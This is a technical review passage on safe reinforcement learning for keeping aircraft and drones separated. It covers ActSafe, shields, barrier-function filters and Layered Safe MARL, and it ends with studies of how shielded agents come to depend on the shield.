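Before trying a policy, ActSafe calculates the policy's expected cost under every model that still fits the data and compares the highest value with the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the agent is considering a policy that passes closer behind crossing traffic. If the plausible models predict costs between 0.02 and 0.15, ActSafe rejects the policy, even though it may well be safe. If data from other flights narrows the range to between 0.03 and 0.08, the agent may try it.

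The agent therefore has to gather information using policies that are already allowed. ActSafe first ignores the reward and chooses the allowed policy expected to visit the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain. As the model improves, the set of allowed policies grows. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent starts maximising reward within that set.

The guarantee still applies only to expected cost, so with a limit of 0.10 an individual episode may include a violation. Reducing the limit to zero would rarely be possible under the third assumption, because a normal distribution allows a disturbance of any size with small probability, and so almost every policy has some chance of failing.

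The proof may also be hard to use for long flights. The number of exploration episodes it requires grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 64 or more. That many episodes guarantee the result, but far fewer may be enough in practice. ActSafe also assumes that the system follows fixed rules, which isn't true when every aircraft is learning, because an intruder's policy changes with every update.

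As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe close to the theory on two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe did not violate the safety limits on either task. A version that used only the model's best prediction, without allowing for errors, violated them. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

For harder tasks, in which simulated robots used camera images, the researchers replaced the exact error bounds with the disagreement between several neural networks. The guarantee does not cover this version. They also gave every algorithm a warm-up period of 200,000 steps in which violations did not count, because a randomly initialised network cannot predict what is safe. A single aircraft making one decision every 12 seconds would need about 667 hours to complete that many steps. After the warm-up, ActSafe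 had far fewer violations than the other algorithms, and slightly lower rewards than one of them.

For separation agents, the warm-up period, which includes the time when violations are most frequent, would have to take place in a simulator. ActSafe would therefore supplement pretraining rather than replace it. Its uncertainty estimates would also need to increase when real traffic differs from the simulator.

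According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), ActSafe might perform poorly while it explores because it ignores the reward during that stage. A successor called SOOPER addresses this problem. It relies on a backup policy and treats any takeover by the backup as the end of the episode, so the agent learns to avoid situations where it would need the backup.

For aircraft, the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) rule could serve as the backup. But aircraft following MVP sometimes lose separation too, particularly in dense traffic, so adding it could not guarantee zero violations. A backup that takes over from the agent also works much like a shield.

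### The two-worlds argument

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for prior knowledge. An agent that has always passed behind crossing traffic cannot tell from experience whether it could safely save time by passing ahead. If the other aircraft holds its speed, the agent passes safely, but if the other aircraft speeds up whenever something crosses ahead of it, the two collide.

Suppose passing ahead is safe in one world and causes a collision in a second, and the agent's observations are the same in both until it tries the manoeuvre. The agent then tries it with the same probability, q, in each world, so it collides with probability q in the second. Guaranteeing no collisions requires q to be zero, but then the agent never learns that passing ahead is safe in the first world.

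Accepting a small risk helps very little. If the total probability of a collision must stay below 1 in 1,000, the probability that the agent ever tries passing ahead must also stay below 1 in 1,000, even in the world where passing ahead is safe.

The agent can escape this dilemma only with information that rules out the second world or reveals it without a collision. Recorded flights might show how other aircraft respond when traffic passes ahead of them. A rule that requires aircraft with right of way to hold their speed would also help, if the agent could rely on others to follow it. Similarly, As and colleagues call safety without any prior knowledge unrealistic. Each of ActSafe's assumptions excludes some of the worlds in which a new policy would fail without warning.

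An agent can gather the missing information for some manoeuvres in small steps. If it passes 10 miles behind other traffic, it can try 9 miles, then 8, and check its predictions each time. It cannot move from passing just behind to passing just ahead in the same way, because the paths in between lead to a collision. ActSafe's guarantee of a nearly optimal policy covers only the policies it can reach by expanding from its starting set. If every policy in that set passes behind, ActSafe may never reach one that passes ahead unless the developer adds a policy that already does so safely.

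## Shields that block unsafe actions during training

A shield uses a predefined model of how aircraft move to check each action the agent proposes, and it blocks any that could lead to a loss of separation. The check does not depend on the agent's weights, so the protection is the same throughout training.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to build a shield. Applied to aircraft, the steps are:

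1. Model the traffic. The developer divides positions and speeds into a finite number of states and lists every state that each action could lead to. The model can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as delays.
2. State the safety rule, for example that no two aircraft may come within 150 metres of each other.
3. Find the safe states. A program first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state from which, whatever the agent does, the wind or other traffic could push it into a marked state. It repeats this until it finds no more, and the unmarked states are safe.
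4. Check each action. An action passes only if every result in the model is a safe state.
5. Substitute a safe action for any action that fails.

The first three steps take place before training, and the last two at every decision.

Working backwards in step 3 makes the shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge.

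Each safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state, so the safe states form a control-invariant safe set. If the aircraft start inside this set and the model includes everything that real traffic can do, no violation occurs during training. If another aircraft can brake harder than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

The number of states limits what a developer can model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. Five variables describe two aircraft at the same altitude. If each variable can take 50 values, there are about 310 million states, but adding a third aircraft raises the total to about 2 quadrillion. Shields for aircraft therefore usually check one pair at a time.

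### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. PPO and DQN both have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. In the earlier example, an untrained network gives slowing down a probability of 70.5 per cent, holding speed 3.5 per cent and speeding up 25.9 per cent. If speeding up is unsafe, the first two probabilities rise to 95.3 and 4.7 per cent. If only slowing down is safe, the aircraft slows down whatever the network's output.

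A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm, but the developer has to decide on the replacement, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value.

Both types of shield prevent the same violations, because only safe actions reach the aircraft. They can affect learning differently, since a post-shield may lead the agent to associate a reward with an action it chose but never carried out.

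Sometimes no action is safe, perhaps because an intruder has appeared at close range. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer handle this case by allowing only the least dangerous actions. This gives the aircraft its best chance of avoiding a violation but does not guarantee that it will avoid one.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield that guards against the worst possible behaviour may block almost everything in busy traffic. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, can instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. For action a in state s,

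risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)

The sum covers every state s′ that could follow. The formula assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this action, but the agent may take another permitted risk at its next decision. An agent that takes the maximum risk at 100 decisions in a row has a 9.5 per cent chance of a violation with a threshold of 0.001, and a 63 per cent chance with a threshold of 0.01. A developer therefore has to set the threshold based on the risk over the whole flight.

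Pranger and Könighofer tested the software on agents moving around small grids. In one test, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava. With a shield set to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it fell in only a few times during training, whereas an agent without a shield fell in throughout training, even after its reward had settled at a reasonable level. In another test, the agent had to avoid a moving opponent. It did so consistently with a shield set to a threshold of zero, but the opponent kept catching the unshielded agent. These results show that a shield can prevent violations during training when the model is accurate. But the grids were far simpler than air traffic, and the software works only for small state spaces.

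### Two aircraft in trail

For two aircraft on the same route, a developer can calculate the safe set by hand. Suppose an air taxi is catching up at 20 metres per second with a slower one that holds its speed. The faster one can reduce this closing speed by 1 metre per second every second, and it makes a decision every 5 seconds. The minimum separation is 150 metres.

If c is the closing speed and a is the braking rate, the gap shrinks by c²/(2a) before the follower stops closing. Here that is 20²/2, or 200 metres, so the follower must start braking when the gap is at least 350 metres. But if it holds its speed now, it cannot start braking for another 5 seconds, in which time the gap shrinks by 100 metres. The smallest gap at which it may hold its speed is therefore

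150 + (20 × 5) + 20²/2 = 450 metres

The table gives the smallest safe gap for each action, if speeding up adds 1 metre per second every second.

| Action for the next 5 seconds | Gap used in those 5 seconds | Gap used by braking afterwards | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 87.5 m | 112.5 m | 350 m |
| Hold speed | 100 m | 200 m | 450 m |
| Speed up | 112.5 m | 312.5 m | 575 m |

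At 500 metres, the shield blocks only speeding up. At 400 metres, it also blocks holding speed. Below 350 metres, no action is safe, although the aircraft are still more than twice the minimum distance apart.

### Backup controllers and barrier functions

A developer does not always need a list of safe actions. In a simplex architecture, the shield switches between the agent and a simple backup controller that engineers already trust:

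action = the agent's action, if the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from the next decision onwards; otherwise, the backup's action

In the trail example, the backup could be full braking. The agent may hold its speed at 460 metres, but at 440 metres the backup takes over. The safe set now depends on the backup as well as the aircraft. A backup that braked half as hard would need 400 metres instead of 200 to stop closing, so it would have to take over much earlier.

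Switching to full braking is abrupt. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the aircraft safe. It uses a function B that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the trail example,

B = gap − 150 − c²/(2a)

The filter then solves this problem at each decision:

minimise (u − u_agent)², subject to (rate of change of B) + γB ≥ 0

Here u_agent is the agent's proposed action, u is the corrected one, and γ is a positive constant unrelated to the discount factor. The constraint lets B shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

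If u is the braking rate, from 0 to 1 metre per second squared, B changes at a rate of −c(1 − u). The constraint becomes

u ≥ 1 − γB/c

The next table compares the two methods for a closing speed of 20 metres per second and γ = 0.1 per second, when the agent selects the action of holding its speed.

| Gap | B | Braking with a backup switch | Braking with a barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 m | 200 | 0 | 0 |
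| 500 m | 150 | 0 | 0.25 m/s² |
| 450 m | 100 | 0 | 0.50 m/s² |
| 400 m | 50 | 1 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² |
| 350 m | 0 | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

The filter begins to brake 100 metres earlier than the switch, but gently. The constraint assumes continuous corrections, so a developer has to allow for the time between decisions. In this example, B can lose at most half its value in 5 seconds, which is safe. If γ were 0.2, the filter would start braking at 450 metres, like the switch, and with a γ above 0.2, it could start too late.

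### Position error and delay

These calculations assume that the shield receives exact positions and that the aircraft responds at once. Suppose instead that each aircraft's reported position could be wrong by 30 metres. The true gap could be 60 metres smaller than the reported one, so the limit for holding speed rises from 450 to 510 metres. With a position error e in the gap and a delay τ, the limit is

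150 + e + c × (5 + τ) + c²/(2a)

The table adds one problem at a time.

| Problem added | Smallest gap for holding speed |
|---|---|
| None | 450 m |
| Each position may be wrong by 30 m | 510 m |
| Reports are 2 seconds old and the aircraft takes 1 second to respond | 570 m |
| The closing speed may be 2 m/s higher than measured | 628 m |
| The aircraft may brake at only 0.5 m/s² | 870 m |

The last problem adds the most, because halving the braking rate doubles the braking distance. Overestimating braking therefore reduces safety more than ignoring moderate position errors. Larger margins also leave less room for traffic, as when a shield keeps aircraft 870 metres apart.

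Some errors have no fixed upper limit. A satellite position, for example, is usually accurate to within a few metres but occasionally wrong by much more. With such errors, a shield can keep the probability of a violation low but cannot rule one out.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose aircraft A, B and C fly along the same route at 30, 50 and 70 metres per second. A is in front and holds its speed. B is 350 metres behind A, and C is 950 metres behind A. As before, each follower can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and the minimum separation is 150 metres.

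Every pair passes the check. B needs 200 metres to match A's speed and C needs 800 metres, which leaves each of them 150 metres behind A. B and C are 600 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, and without A they would need only 350 metres. But if both brake to stay clear of A, they end up in the same place.

No other choice of speeds helps, because B must brake fully to stay clear of A and C is already braking as hard as it can. To stop 150 metres behind B, C would have had to start braking at least 1,100 metres behind A.

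A state that is safe for every pair of aircraft but not for the whole group lies in a "leaky corner". This problem can occur even when aircraft can turn. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, simulated three air taxis that could both turn and change speed. Each pair started inside its safe set and all three aircraft tried to avoid one another, but they still lost separation.

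Poor coordination can cause the same result even when a solution exists. In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) simulated three vehicles that each avoided whichever neighbour was most dangerous. Vehicles 1 and 3 avoided each other, although one could have done it alone, while vehicles 2 and 3 got closer. Then 2 and 3 avoided each other while 1 and 3 got closer. They kept alternating until they were too close.

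Chen and colleagues solved this by assigning avoidance in a circle, so that vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, 2 avoids 3, and 3 avoids 1. They proved that three vehicles stay apart under this rule if they start in a suitable safe state. The proof does not extend to four vehicles because each can reliably avoid only one other, which leaves two of the six pairs uncovered. With eight vehicles, 20 of the 28 pairs are uncovered. In simulations with up to eight vehicles, the method still did much better than uncoordinated avoidance. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) proposes dividing larger groups into teams, so that a guarantee for a few vehicles can cover many.

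### Layered Safe MARL

In an approach called Layered Safe MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Choi and colleagues trained a policy to avoid meeting several aircraft at once and used a filter to handle the most dangerous pair.

The policy is a neural network that can take any number of neighbouring aircraft as input. For air taxis, it observes traffic within 5 kilometres and chooses a turn rate and an acceleration every second. Its rewards encourage the aircraft to pass through a series of waypoints at the right heading and speed.

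The filter relies on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a way to calculate safe sets for continuous motion. For each relative position, heading and pair of speeds, the researchers calculated the largest separation that two aircraft could maintain from then on:

V(x) = maximum over both aircraft's actions of (smallest future distance between them)

The pair is in its safe set if V is at least the required separation. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor and did not have to be repeated during flight.

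At each decision, the system calculates B, which is V minus the required separation, for every neighbour in range. The neighbour with the lowest B is the most urgent. A barrier-function filter then finds the smallest total change to both aircraft's actions that satisfies the constraint on B. Both aircraft solve the same problem, and each carries out its own part of the solution. This depends on both aircraft cooperating. If aircraft 1's most urgent neighbour is aircraft 2, but aircraft 2's is aircraft 3, then aircraft 2 may not make the manoeuvre that aircraft 1's calculation relies on.

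To keep such cases rare, the researchers calculated a potential conflict range, the distance beyond which an aircraft can stay safe from another whatever the other does. With a required separation of 2,200 feet (671 metres), the range was 4,600 feet (1,402 metres). They proved that the ownship can stay clear of all its neighbours if every pair is in its safe set and no more than one neighbour is inside this range. They therefore penalised the policy for closing in on neighbours inside the range only when there were at least two. The proof covers a single ownship and does not guarantee the safety of traffic as a whole, because the neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with one another.

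Choi and colleagues used no filter and no safety penalty for the first half of training. They then switched the filter on with a required separation of zero and gradually raised it to the full distance. They did this to let the policy explore and keep it from becoming too cautious, but nothing prevented violations in the first half, when the policy was at its worst. They published no count of violations during training. Their schedule works in a simulator, but with real aircraft the filter would have to enforce the full distance from the start.

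### Air taxi tests

After training, Choi and colleagues simulated peak traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, with a required separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres). They compared three policies over 25 random episodes in each of two scenarios, one with eight air taxis merging into a single corridor and the other with 16 flying along two crossing corridors. A poster by Choi and colleagues indicates that the filter was on during testing even for the policy trained without it.

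| Scenario | Training | Average flight time | Time in loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% |
| Merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% |
| Merging | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| Crossing | No filter or penalty | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Crossing | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method had the shortest flights and the fewest violations in both scenarios. In the crossing scenario, its violation percentage was almost the same as for the policy trained without a filter, but its flights were a third shorter. If the percentages refer to flying time, time in violation per flight fell from about 0.57 to 0.37 seconds in the crossing scenario and from 0.37 to 0.09 seconds in the merging scenario.

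Training with the filter alone more than doubled the percentage in the crossing scenario, so using a filter in training does not reliably make the policy safer. The penalty for meeting several aircraft at once seems to explain the difference in results, although 25 episodes is a small sample for such rare events.

No policy eliminated violations, even with the filter on. The air taxis had to fly at 60 knots or more, so they could not stop, and they could change speed only slowly. Several aircraft in a small area could therefore run out of safe options.

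### Drone tests and ablations

The filter did better with small drones that could hover. In a simulation with eight drones, up from four in training, Layered Safe MARL had no losses of separation in 25 episodes. Drones were in violation 9.1 per cent of the time with a learned barrier function and 8.8 per cent with a simpler, hand-designed one.

Choi and colleagues also flew three real Crazyflie quadrotors through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 13 seconds with the full method and 25 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint while others were passing, and that drone had to go round again. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the experiment did not test onboard sensors.

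The researchers then ran an ablation study, removing or replacing parts of the method to measure the effect of each. They tested nine versions in simulation, with 100 random episodes per scenario. The table gives five of the versions. "Crowded" is the share of time a drone had more than one neighbour inside the potential conflict range.

| Training | Waypoints reached out of 2, four drones | Crowded, four drones | Waypoints reached out of 3, six drones | Crowded, six drones |
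|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 1.62 | 8.7% | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| Filter without gradual tightening | 1.58 | 7.2% | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Filter with gradual tightening | 1.75 | 5.3% | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Same, with a penalty for each correction | 1.26 | 2.7% | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Same, with a penalty for crowding (full method) | 1.78 | 5.4% | 2.42 | 15.1% |

Tightening the filter gradually helped the drones reach more waypoints, which supports the researchers' concern that a strict filter makes the policy too cautious. Penalising every filter correction kept the drones furthest apart but left them much worse at their task. The crowding penalty made little difference with four drones and slightly more with six. In a third scenario, with three drones, the version without any penalty reached slightly more waypoints than the full method (2.78 compared with 2.71).

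Across the nine versions, drones lost separation only in four-drone episodes that began with drones already too close together. Choi and colleagues did not report how often this happened. If a simulator placed four drones at random in a square 4 metres wide, with a required separation of half a metre, nearly a quarter of episodes would begin with a violation. A shield cannot prevent these violations, so a developer should check that each starting position is inside the safe set, because meeting the minimum distance is not enough.

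### Spacing aircraft in corridors

Newer work tries to keep aircraft from bunching up. Low, Aloor and colleagues (2026) simulated eight air taxis merging into a corridor in *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination*. Their system, which does not learn, calculates how soon each aircraft could reach the entrance, gives priority to the closest, and makes the others adjust their paths to arrive 10 seconds apart. A filter corrects any remaining danger.

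The study compared three filters. The first made each aircraft respond only to its most dangerous neighbour. The second did the same but made the lower-priority aircraft give way where possible. The third calculated the actions of all eight aircraft together. A run counted as successful if every aircraft reached the corridor without a violation.

| Filter | Successful runs out of 100, no spacing | Successful runs out of 100, with spacing | Time in violation, no spacing | Time in violation, with spacing |
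|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 43 | 7.84% | 2.08% |
| Most dangerous neighbour | 90 | 95 | 0.19% | 0.12% |
| Same, with priorities | 87 | 96 | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| All aircraft together | 72 | 93 | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The filters prevented most violations, and spacing made each filter more effective. But with both a filter and spacing, the last aircraft took about 98 seconds to arrive, compared with 78 seconds with neither. The filter that calculated all the actions together did not guarantee safety either, because its constraints still came from pairs of aircraft. With spacing, its violations were more frequent but milder than those of the other filters.

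A learned policy can also organise traffic in corridors, but it still needs a shield. Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, trained a policy with five aircraft in one corridor and tested it without further training in networks with up to 18 corridors and up to 40 aircraft. The policy had no shield and learned to keep aircraft apart through rewards and penalties alone. In the largest network, aircraft were within 150 metres of another aircraft for 3.3 to 4.2 per cent of the time. Where one merge followed another, the figure reached 5.8 per cent.

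Aloor and colleagues describe this as the share of time in which a separate safety system would need to intervene. The true share would probably be higher, because such a system has to act before the aircraft are within 150 metres of each other. Their aircraft could brake at 1 metre per second squared and made a decision every second. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the system would have to act while the aircraft were still at least 370 metres apart. Aloor and colleagues suggest adding a filter like the ones Choi and Low used.

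### Always keeping a backup trajectory

Checking complete flight paths instead of pairwise safe sets can avoid the safety failures that occur where those sets meet. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) does this for aircraft flying in formation. A leader follows a path that a program has already checked for obstacles, and the followers can join that path whenever they need to.

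Each follower plans a preferred trajectory, then looks for a backup route from some point on that trajectory to a free place on the leader's path. It checks the whole plan against the obstacles and every other aircraft's current plan. If the new plan is safe, the follower commits to it and shares it. If not, it continues with its previous plan, which ends in a safe backup.

The proof is that if all the aircraft start with compatible plans, and none adopts a plan that conflicts with the others, their plans stay compatible. This works for any number of aircraft because each new plan has to fit with all the others. In the earlier example, C could not commit to a place 150 metres behind A if B had already taken it.

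In 100 simulated trials with one leader, two followers and 25 obstacles, the method had no collisions. A barrier-function filter avoided collisions in 22 trials, and a planner that repeatedly optimised the next part of the flight avoided them in 68. The planner kept closer to the formation, with an average error of 4.3 metres compared with 6.3. Vielmetti and colleagues flew three real quadrotors through a narrow gate five times without a collision, but they calculated those paths in advance.

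The method could in principle protect a learning agent, because its check does not depend on what produced the preferred trajectory. An untrained network could propose erratic paths, and the aircraft would fly only the parts that left a safe backup. The researchers did not test this. Their proof also assumes that messages arrive instantly, that no two aircraft update their plans at the same moment, and that every aircraft starts with a safe plan. Separate flights over a city have no shared leader, so each would need another backup, such as a reserved place to hold, and these places could run out in dense traffic.

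## What agents learn when a shield protects them

When a shield replaces an agent's unsafe action, the agent doesn't experience the violation that action could have caused, so it may never learn that the action was unsafe. This does no harm while the shield works. But if a sensor fails, or the traffic does something the shield's model leaves out, the agent may have to keep the aircraft apart on its own.

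The two air taxis in the earlier example are on the same route, now 400 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, with a minimum separation of 150 metres. The agent proposes to hold its speed, but the shield brakes instead, and the gap never falls below 200 metres. Without the shield, holding speed for one 5-second decision would reduce the gap to 100 metres, even if the air taxi then braked as hard as it could.

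### Which action the agent records

What the agent learns from this encounter depends on what goes into its training data. Suppose it uses DQN, all its estimates start at 0, and slowing down leads to a return of −0.020, including a 0.001 penalty for changing speed. The table shows the estimates after many such encounters.

| What the agent records | Estimate for holding speed | Estimate for slowing down | Choice without the shield |
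|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.020 | −0.020 | Either |
| Proposed action, with the speed-change penalty based on the proposal | −0.019 | −0.020 | Hold speed |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 0.01 for each intervention | −0.030 | −0.020 | Slow down |
| Executed action | 0 | −0.020 | Hold speed |

The agent learns to slow down by itself only with the penalty for interventions. In the second row, it scores 0.001 higher by letting the shield brake. In the last row, it never records holding speed at this distance, so its estimate for that action keeps its starting value and the action looks best. A neural network's estimate would change as the agent learned about similar situations, but it would still not be based on any experience of holding speed there.

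When a shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, the agent also learns nothing about what those actions would do. Blocking can also distort its estimates for safe actions, because DQN's target uses the highest estimate in the next state, which may belong to a blocked action. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) avoids this distortion by leaving blocked actions out of both the choice and the target.

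Recording executed actions also causes a problem for PPO, because its update assumes that the recorded actions came from its own policy. If the policy chooses to brake 5 per cent of the time but the shield always brakes, the data contain only braking. Once the value function has learned to predict the result, the advantage of braking averages zero, and the updates no longer make braking more likely. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore say that on-policy algorithms must store the action the policy proposed. Off-policy algorithms can store either action, and may treat the shield's action as an expert's.

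### The 880-agent ablation

Hamilton and colleagues tested these choices on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. They trained PPO and SAC agents in five ways:

1. With no shield and no safety penalty.
2. With no shield and a penalty for violations.
3. With a shield, recording the proposed action.
4. The same, with a penalty for each intervention.
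5. With a shield, recording the executed action.

The researchers used four types of shield for the spacecraft: two backup switches and two barrier-function filters. One of each pair relied on a safe set defined in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the spacecraft safe. The pendulum had only one type of shield. The researchers trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations, and tested each agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

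To dock, a spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shields enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. The table gives the results for PPO in two dimensions with a backup switch that used a predefined safe set.

| Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Steps in violation, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield or penalty | 60% | 47% | 51% |
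| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 0.2% |
| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Shield, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | Almost 100% |

Without a penalty, the shielded agents still docked when the researchers switched the shield off, but they broke the limits for two thirds of the flight. The agents with neither a shield nor a penalty broke them for half of it. They had experienced many violations in training, but breaking the speed limit did not reduce their reward, so they had no reason to avoid it. An agent therefore needs both experience of violations and a penalty for them to learn to stay within the limits. This fits the researchers' conclusion that reward design generally matters more than safe exploration.

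PPO agents performed very badly in almost every experiment when they recorded the executed action. Even on the pendulum, these agents balanced for an average of 65 steps without the shield, while the other PPO agents balanced for all 200 with or without it. SAC agents that recorded the executed action balanced for all 200.

The next table compares the four shields for PPO agents that received a penalty for interventions.

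| Shield | Docked in 2D, on / off | Steps in violation in 2D, off | Docked in 3D, on / off | Steps in violation in 3D, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup switch, predefined safe set | 88% / 89% | 0.2% | 94% / 93% | 0.2% |
| Backup switch, simulated backup | 73% / 46% | 36% | 89% / 92% | 0.2% |
| Barrier filter, predefined safe set | 93% / 80% | 39% | 89% / 89% | 0.9% |
| Barrier filter, simulated backup | 95% / 77% | 43% | 3% / 0% | 88% |

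Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on a shield, partly by chance, and that penalizing interventions makes dependence less likely. They found that the backup switch with a predefined safe set worked best for training. A switch intervenes later than a barrier filter, so the agent encounters more varied situations. In three dimensions, the filter in the last row intervened at every step and even stopped agents that had learned to dock without a shield, so this result probably reflects a faulty or far too restrictive shield.

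Some of these differences may be due to chance. For each type of shield, the researchers trained a comparison group of agents with a violation penalty and no shield. These four groups should have performed about equally, but in two-dimensional tests with the shield off, they docked in 68, 69, 93 and 76 per cent of tests. A gap of 10 or 20 points between two types of shield is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

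The penalty for an intervention was also smaller, at 0.001 per step, compared with at least 0.1 for exceeding the maximum velocity without a shield. A larger penalty might have further reduced the agents' dependence on the shield, but the researchers left that question for later work.

They also report that PPO benefited more from shields than SAC did, and more often became dependent on them. They suggest that a shield guides PPO towards good behaviour but keeps SAC from exploring unfamiliar actions, as it is designed to do. However, no group of SAC agents docked in more than about 11 per cent of tests, and the researchers had chosen the rewards for PPO. The docking results are therefore weak evidence of how dependent a competent SAC agent would be.

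### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues undertook such a large study partly because they distrusted earlier results. When they tried to replicate published comparisons using the original code, they found that some favoured the safe method:

- The safe agents started from an easier range of conditions.
- The ordinary agents had to learn to continue after failures that no real machine could recover from, such as a crash.
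- The researchers had tuned the settings of the safe method and left the ordinary method at its defaults.

After they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Many studies also reported only a single training run, which lets researchers pick a lucky one. Hamilton and colleagues recommend averaging over at least five random seeds and reporting the spread of results.

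The same errors could easily affect studies of aircraft separation. If shielded episodes always begin inside the safe set, but unshielded ones sometimes begin with aircraft already too close together, the shield will seem to prevent violations that no agent could have avoided.

### Filtering while training a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a much clearer case of dependence. They trained a simulated quadrotor with PPO to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond the area it was allowed to use. Their shield planned 0.4 seconds ahead and corrected any action that did not leave a safe path. They also made sure each episode began in a state the shield could keep safe, and subtracted this penalty from the reward:

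penalty = α × (size of the correction)²

The agent therefore receives a larger penalty for an action that needs a large correction than for one that is only slightly unsafe. The table compares this method with ordinary training, using five random seeds for each setting. The return, which has a maximum of 250, measures only how closely the quadrotor followed the path.

| Training | Steps in violation during training | Return, shield on | Return, shield off |
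|---|---|---|---|
| No shield or penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No shield, best violation penalty | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Shield, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Shield, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Shield, α = 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Shield, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

The agents with the two smallest penalties could hardly fly the path without the shield. With α = 10, the average return was the same with the shield on or off, although the results varied more without it. Without the shield, agents from every training method broke the limits, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. No agent broke the limits with the shield on, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping it on permanently.

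The shield let some violations through during training because the researchers had relaxed its limits slightly so that it could always find a solution. It prevented far fewer violations in a second, noisier simulator, which they used to prepare agents for a real quadrotor. There, shielded agents were in violation for 2.7 to 11.9 per cent of training steps, depending on the penalty. The shield allowed for the average prediction error plus three standard deviations, but the largest error was more than twice that allowance.

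### Spacecraft inspection and shield removal

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) describes a PPO agent that flies around another spacecraft to inspect its surface. A barrier filter enforces limits on distance, speed, pointing direction, temperature and power. The agent records the action it proposed and receives no penalty when the filter intervenes.

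At the start of training, the unshielded agents were in violation for almost the whole of each episode, while the shielded ones hardly ever were. The shielded agents also inspected almost every point from the beginning, because the shield kept them from crashing or drifting away and ending the episode early. After training, both groups completed the inspection:

| Measure | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
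| Steps in violation | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Fuel use (change in velocity) | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time taken | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

Dunlap and colleagues tested each agent only as they had trained it, with or without the shield. The 0.2 per cent therefore measures the agent and the shield together, and the agent alone might do much worse. Most of the unshielded agents' violations were of a speed limit that their reward did not include.

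In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) instead trained separate agents without the shield. Their agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a hovering quadrotor, and choose how long to wait before the next correction. Longer waits save communication but are riskier. Without the shield, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the quadrotor. The cart and quadrotor also strayed much further from their targets. However, the researchers also removed the penalty for interventions, so either change could explain the results.

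No agent trained with the shield was tested without it in these experiments, but the SAC results give indirect evidence of how such an agent would behave. The SAC agents never triggered the shield in 100 test episodes per setting, so switching it off would have changed nothing in those episodes. The reward subtracted 100 for each intervention, which probably taught the agents to stay well clear of situations that would trigger the shield. The agents could still depend on it in situations that the tests did not include.

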